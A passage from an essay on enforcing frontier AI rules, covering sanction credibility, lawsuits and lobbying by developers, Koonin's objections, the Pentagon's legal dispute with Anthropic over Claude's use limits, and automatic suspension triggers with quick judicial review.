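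But the developer would do better to obey if it thought the chance of suspension was above one in six. A government can create that much doubt by building a reputation for carrying out threats even when doing so is painful. If forgiving this breach encouraged four more like it, forgiveness would cost $25 billion in total, more than the suspension would. But the official who orders a suspension takes the blame for the hospital outage it causes this week, while a successor deals with the later breaches.

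In 2012 HSBC admitted failing to stop Mexican drug cartels from laundering money through the bank. It paid $1.9 billion, but the US Justice Department did not prosecute it. A congressional report later found that the department's leaders had rejected a recommendation to prosecute, partly because they feared the effect on the financial system.

Armed forces can also become dependent on a model, and a government that needs months to replace it can't credibly threaten to shut it off immediately. When President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology in February 2026, he gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. The military also used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after its talks with the company had collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

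Relations with a rival state can also make a government back down. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had broken an earlier settlement over illegal exports. ZTE depended on American chips and stopped its main operations within weeks. Trump intervened during trade talks with China, and the department lifted the ban in July. ZTE still paid a $1 billion fine and put another $400 million in escrow, but the strongest sanction had lasted only three months. In an AI race, a government would also consider how many months a sanction would set back its own leading developer against a foreign rival.

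### How developers can resist lawfully

A lawsuit can stop enforcement before any court decides whether a law is valid. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a case against Colorado's law on AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. On 27 April the court issued an order, agreed between the parties, that bars the state's attorney general from investigating or penalising certain violations, as Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) explains. Colorado's law isn't a frontier AI law, but a lawsuit could stop enforcement of frontier rules in the same way.

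The order protects companies from punishment for violations committed up to 14 days after the court rules on a request to block the law temporarily. The challenger doesn't have to file that request until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final regulations, which the state was still writing in October. The order also covers a replacement law that takes effect in January 2027. From then on, each month of delay adds a month of violations that the attorney general can't punish. The court has reduced p to zero for those violations, although it hasn't struck down either law.

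A second method is pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. The President can't repeal a state law by himself, but in a December 2025 executive order he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Federal Trade Commission has also argued, in a proposed statement, that some state restrictions conflict with federal consumer law.

Developers reasonably complain about having to follow many different sets of state rules. Whether pre-empting those rules weakens enforcement depends on what replaces them. The FRONTIER Act would replace them with higher penalties, but a law that only displaced state rules would leave developers facing almost no enforcement.

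Lobbying can stop a rule before it becomes law. The GAIN AI Act would have given American companies the chance to buy advanced chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. Eastland reports that in 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying effort, backed by the White House, that got the measure removed from the annual defence bill. The bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, claims that Nvidia spent $5 million on the campaign. If he is right, that was a small sum for Nvidia, which earned $2.4 billion from China in the three months to October 2026, or about $5 million every five hours.

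Nvidia's money helped it win in 2025, but the White House's support probably mattered more. That victory may not last, because congressional leaders have agreed to include Banks's next attempt, the AI Overwatch Act, in this year's defence bill. The act would block sales of more advanced chips to China for at least 18 months.

A developer can also threaten to leave. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. Withdrawing a product from one market is fairly easy, but moving a frontier laboratory out of the United States would be much harder. The laboratory would need tens of thousands of chips in another country, and it could lose the November export rule's exemption for American buyers if it moved its headquarters.

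### Koonin's case against regulating development

Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, takes the threat to leave more seriously. Steven Koonin, a former US under secretary for science, accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI. He thinks that rules meant to restrain the development of more capable models face three obstacles:

- Inspectors have little to inspect. Nuclear weapons need enrichment plants and rare materials, while AI needs commercial chips, published methods and files that anyone can copy in seconds.
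- States follow agreements when doing so is cheap. AI brings military power as well as wealth, so the temptation to cheat would grow as the technology improved.
- AI has too many useful applications. Doctors, farmers and software developers would all oppose lasting restraint, so no administration could keep it up.

He also argues that bank supervision is a poor model. Banks can't escape their supervisors because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI laboratory that found supervision intolerable could relocate, spread its work out or publish its models.

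The first obstacle is real for small models but much weaker at the frontier. Koonin writes that training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented machines looks no different from weather forecasting. But few organisations could assemble the tens of thousands of chips needed for a frontier training run without anyone noticing. Much as a bank needs a charter, frontier developers also need new chips, cloud contracts and loans, and a government can attach conditions to all three. It can't do much about a laboratory that responds by publishing its model weights, so it would have to restrict publication first.

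The second obstacle mainly concerns treaties, because a domestic rule doesn't require China's agreement. Koonin replies that slowing only Western developers would be "strategic abdication". That objection is serious for a long pause but much weaker for rules on incident reporting or outside evaluation, which take little time. Protecting weights from theft would help a country stay ahead.

Koonin's third point explains well why governments forgive violations. But delaying the next model doesn't take the current one away from a doctor who uses it. Enforcement is hardest when people already depend on a model, and a regulator can avoid many of those cases by acting before release.

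Koonin's own proposals also need enforcement. He would require frontier laboratories to keep detailed records of capabilities, tests and incidents for a government body that could demand changes before a problem became a crisis. A developer would obey such a body only if it expected a penalty for refusing. Koonin's case against binding domestic rules is therefore weaker than his strong case against promises of global control.

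### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The armed forces and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used a model after delivery or switch it off. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out this history in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

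In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do for surveillance.

On 24 February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply its models without the limits. He was threatening to treat the same company either as a danger to national security or as essential.

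Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March, and a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the justification. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

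The Pentagon had relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a 2010 military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
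| Main reason | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The law depends on a supplier's conduct, whatever its motive |

In the California case, the government backed away from its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in military use. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining claim was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's statements to the press. Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against protected speech and had denied Anthropic a hearing. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from all dealings with the company, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

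The Washington court reached the opposite result under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions and said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

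Henderson's reading seems closer to the purpose of a law against sabotage, since Anthropic had stated its limits openly in the contract. The majority is right that a buyer can't test everything an AI model might refuse to do, but that is true of every AI supplier. Anthropic argues that the ruling could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

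On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

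For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the rest of the government can still use it. Officials also kept talking with Anthropic about its Mythos model, and Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

The case shows that a government can use strong powers over a developer for purposes other than safety, here to try to remove safety limits. The courts were Anthropic's main protection, but an incomplete one. By the time Lin blocked the broadest measures, 17 days after Anthropic sued, more than 100 business customers had asked about the consequences of dealing with the company. The Pentagon could also keep a narrower ban by winning under just one of its two statutes.

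When the appeals court refused to suspend that ban in April, it stressed that it would not lightly override the Pentagon's judgment during a war. A group of 149 former judges argued that national security is no exception to ordinary judicial review, according to Gibson Dunn (2026), the law firm that filed their brief.

### When obeying doesn't protect a company

Unfair punishment also weakens deterrence. If a company that obeys has a chance q of being punished anyway, breaking the rule adds only the difference between p and q to its risk. The compliance condition becomes:

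(p − q)S + L ≥ G

Suppose a company that breaks the rules has a 50% chance of a $1 billion sanction. If compliant companies are never sanctioned, the expected sanction gives a company a $500 million incentive to comply. If compliant companies have a 20% chance of the same sanction, the incentive falls to $300 million.

Lin concluded from a government filing that simply accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February wouldn't have spared Anthropic the threatened measures. If so, the threat was weaker, because giving in would have done little to protect the company.

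The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came while both lawsuits were pending, so outsiders had reason to wonder whether safety was the only motive. An AFP report in Japan Today included objections from people who otherwise disagree about regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports AI rules, said officials shouldn't make such decisions "impulsively" or under "political favoritism". Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said a functioning administration would have asked Anthropic for more tests or safeguards before release. The entrepreneur Martin Varsavsky warned that the order left every startup building frontier models at the government's mercy.

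Defenders of the order included the investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Dean Ball, another former Trump adviser, accused the defenders of intellectual dishonesty because they had fiercely attacked regulation under President Biden. Some observers also blamed Anthropic for inviting intervention by warning about AI risks for years. That argument is weak because a company can support regulation and still object to an order that gives no reasons.

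### Ways to bind the government

A legislature can make forgiveness harder by writing that officials "must" act instead of "may", but even then they may not act. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it and repeatedly extended that instruction during the year. American courts rarely force an agency to prosecute, following the Supreme Court's decision in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985).

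A duty is stronger if someone outside the government can enforce it. The Clean Water Act lets people harmed by pollution sue the polluter if the authorities do nothing within 60 days of receiving notice. Private lawsuits would work for visible breaches of AI rules, such as continuing to serve a suspended model. They would rarely catch secret training, because outsiders wouldn't know whom to sue or be able to show harm.

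Having several independent enforcers makes it harder for a developer to persuade them all to forgive a breach. If each of three enforcers has a 40% chance of acting on a breach, the chance that at least one acts is 78%. New York's new enforcement unit could act when the federal government hesitates. But more enforcers also increase the risk of unfair action. If each of the three has a 5% chance of wrongly pursuing an honest company, the chance that at least one does is 14%. The Pentagon had a similar advantage over Anthropic because it could use two statutes.

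Published reasons make abuse easier to expose. Lin could compare the Pentagon's written justification with its emails, its earlier praise of Claude and the order of events, which made the justification look much less convincing. A law should require officials to publish their reasons when they act and when they decline to act on a confirmed breach, with only truly sensitive details removed.

Court review has to be quick enough to matter. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that the 2018 supply-chain law lets a company go directly to the appeals court within 60 days of notice. Even on an accelerated timetable, the court took 200 days to decide Anthropic's case. The June order lasted only 18 days, so a ruling at that speed would have come long after it ended. A frontier AI law could require a first ruling within ten days, for example.

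### Automatic action and the correction of mistakes

An automatic trigger takes the decision away from officials who might excuse a violation. Since 1991 American law has required bank regulators to take set steps as a bank's capital falls, and normally to close the bank within 90 days once its capital drops to about 2% of its assets. After the financial crisis, the Government Accountability Office found that these rules hadn't prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund. Capital often falls only after a bank is in serious trouble, so an AI trigger would need a measure that gives earlier warning, such as a missed test.

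Automatic enforcement also leads to more mistakes, because nobody checks whether a case is unusual. In a hypothetical example, developers commit two serious breaches a year, and monitoring also produces 40 harmless alerts.

| | Breaches stopped in a year | Mistaken suspensions in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic rule: acts on 90% of breaches and 5% of harmless alerts | 1.8 | 2 |
| Officials decide: they act on 50% of breaches and 1% of harmless alerts | 1 | 0.4 |

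The automatic rule stops 0.8 more breaches a year but causes 1.6 more mistaken suspensions. It is worth having only if an unstopped breach does more than twice as much harm as a mistaken suspension. If a court could end a mistaken suspension in three days instead of 30, each mistake might do a tenth of the harm, and the automatic rule would be better in many more cases.

The best arrangement is probably an automatic suspension that an independent judge can lift quickly. Giving a minister the power to lift it would bring back the commitment problem, since the developer would lobby the minister. Even with an independent judge, the government could still withdraw the rule. In January 2016 China introduced automatic halts to stock trading, which closed the market early on two of the first four trading days. Regulators suspended the system that week.

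Backup systems reduce the pressure to abandon such a rule. If hospitals, banks and the armed forces could switch to another model, the suspension in the first example might cost the country $4 billion instead of $20 billion. The government would then prefer suspension to a $5 billion risk. The developer would expect this and take the test, so the country would avoid the $4 billion loss. Backup systems would also limit the damage from a mistaken suspension.

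In February Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors. Having alternatives should have made his threat to drop the company more credible, but the Pentagon still needed months to switch. Regulators could require essential services to practise regularly with a backup model, as hospitals test their emergency generators. The backup should come from a different developer, because otherwise one order could stop both models.
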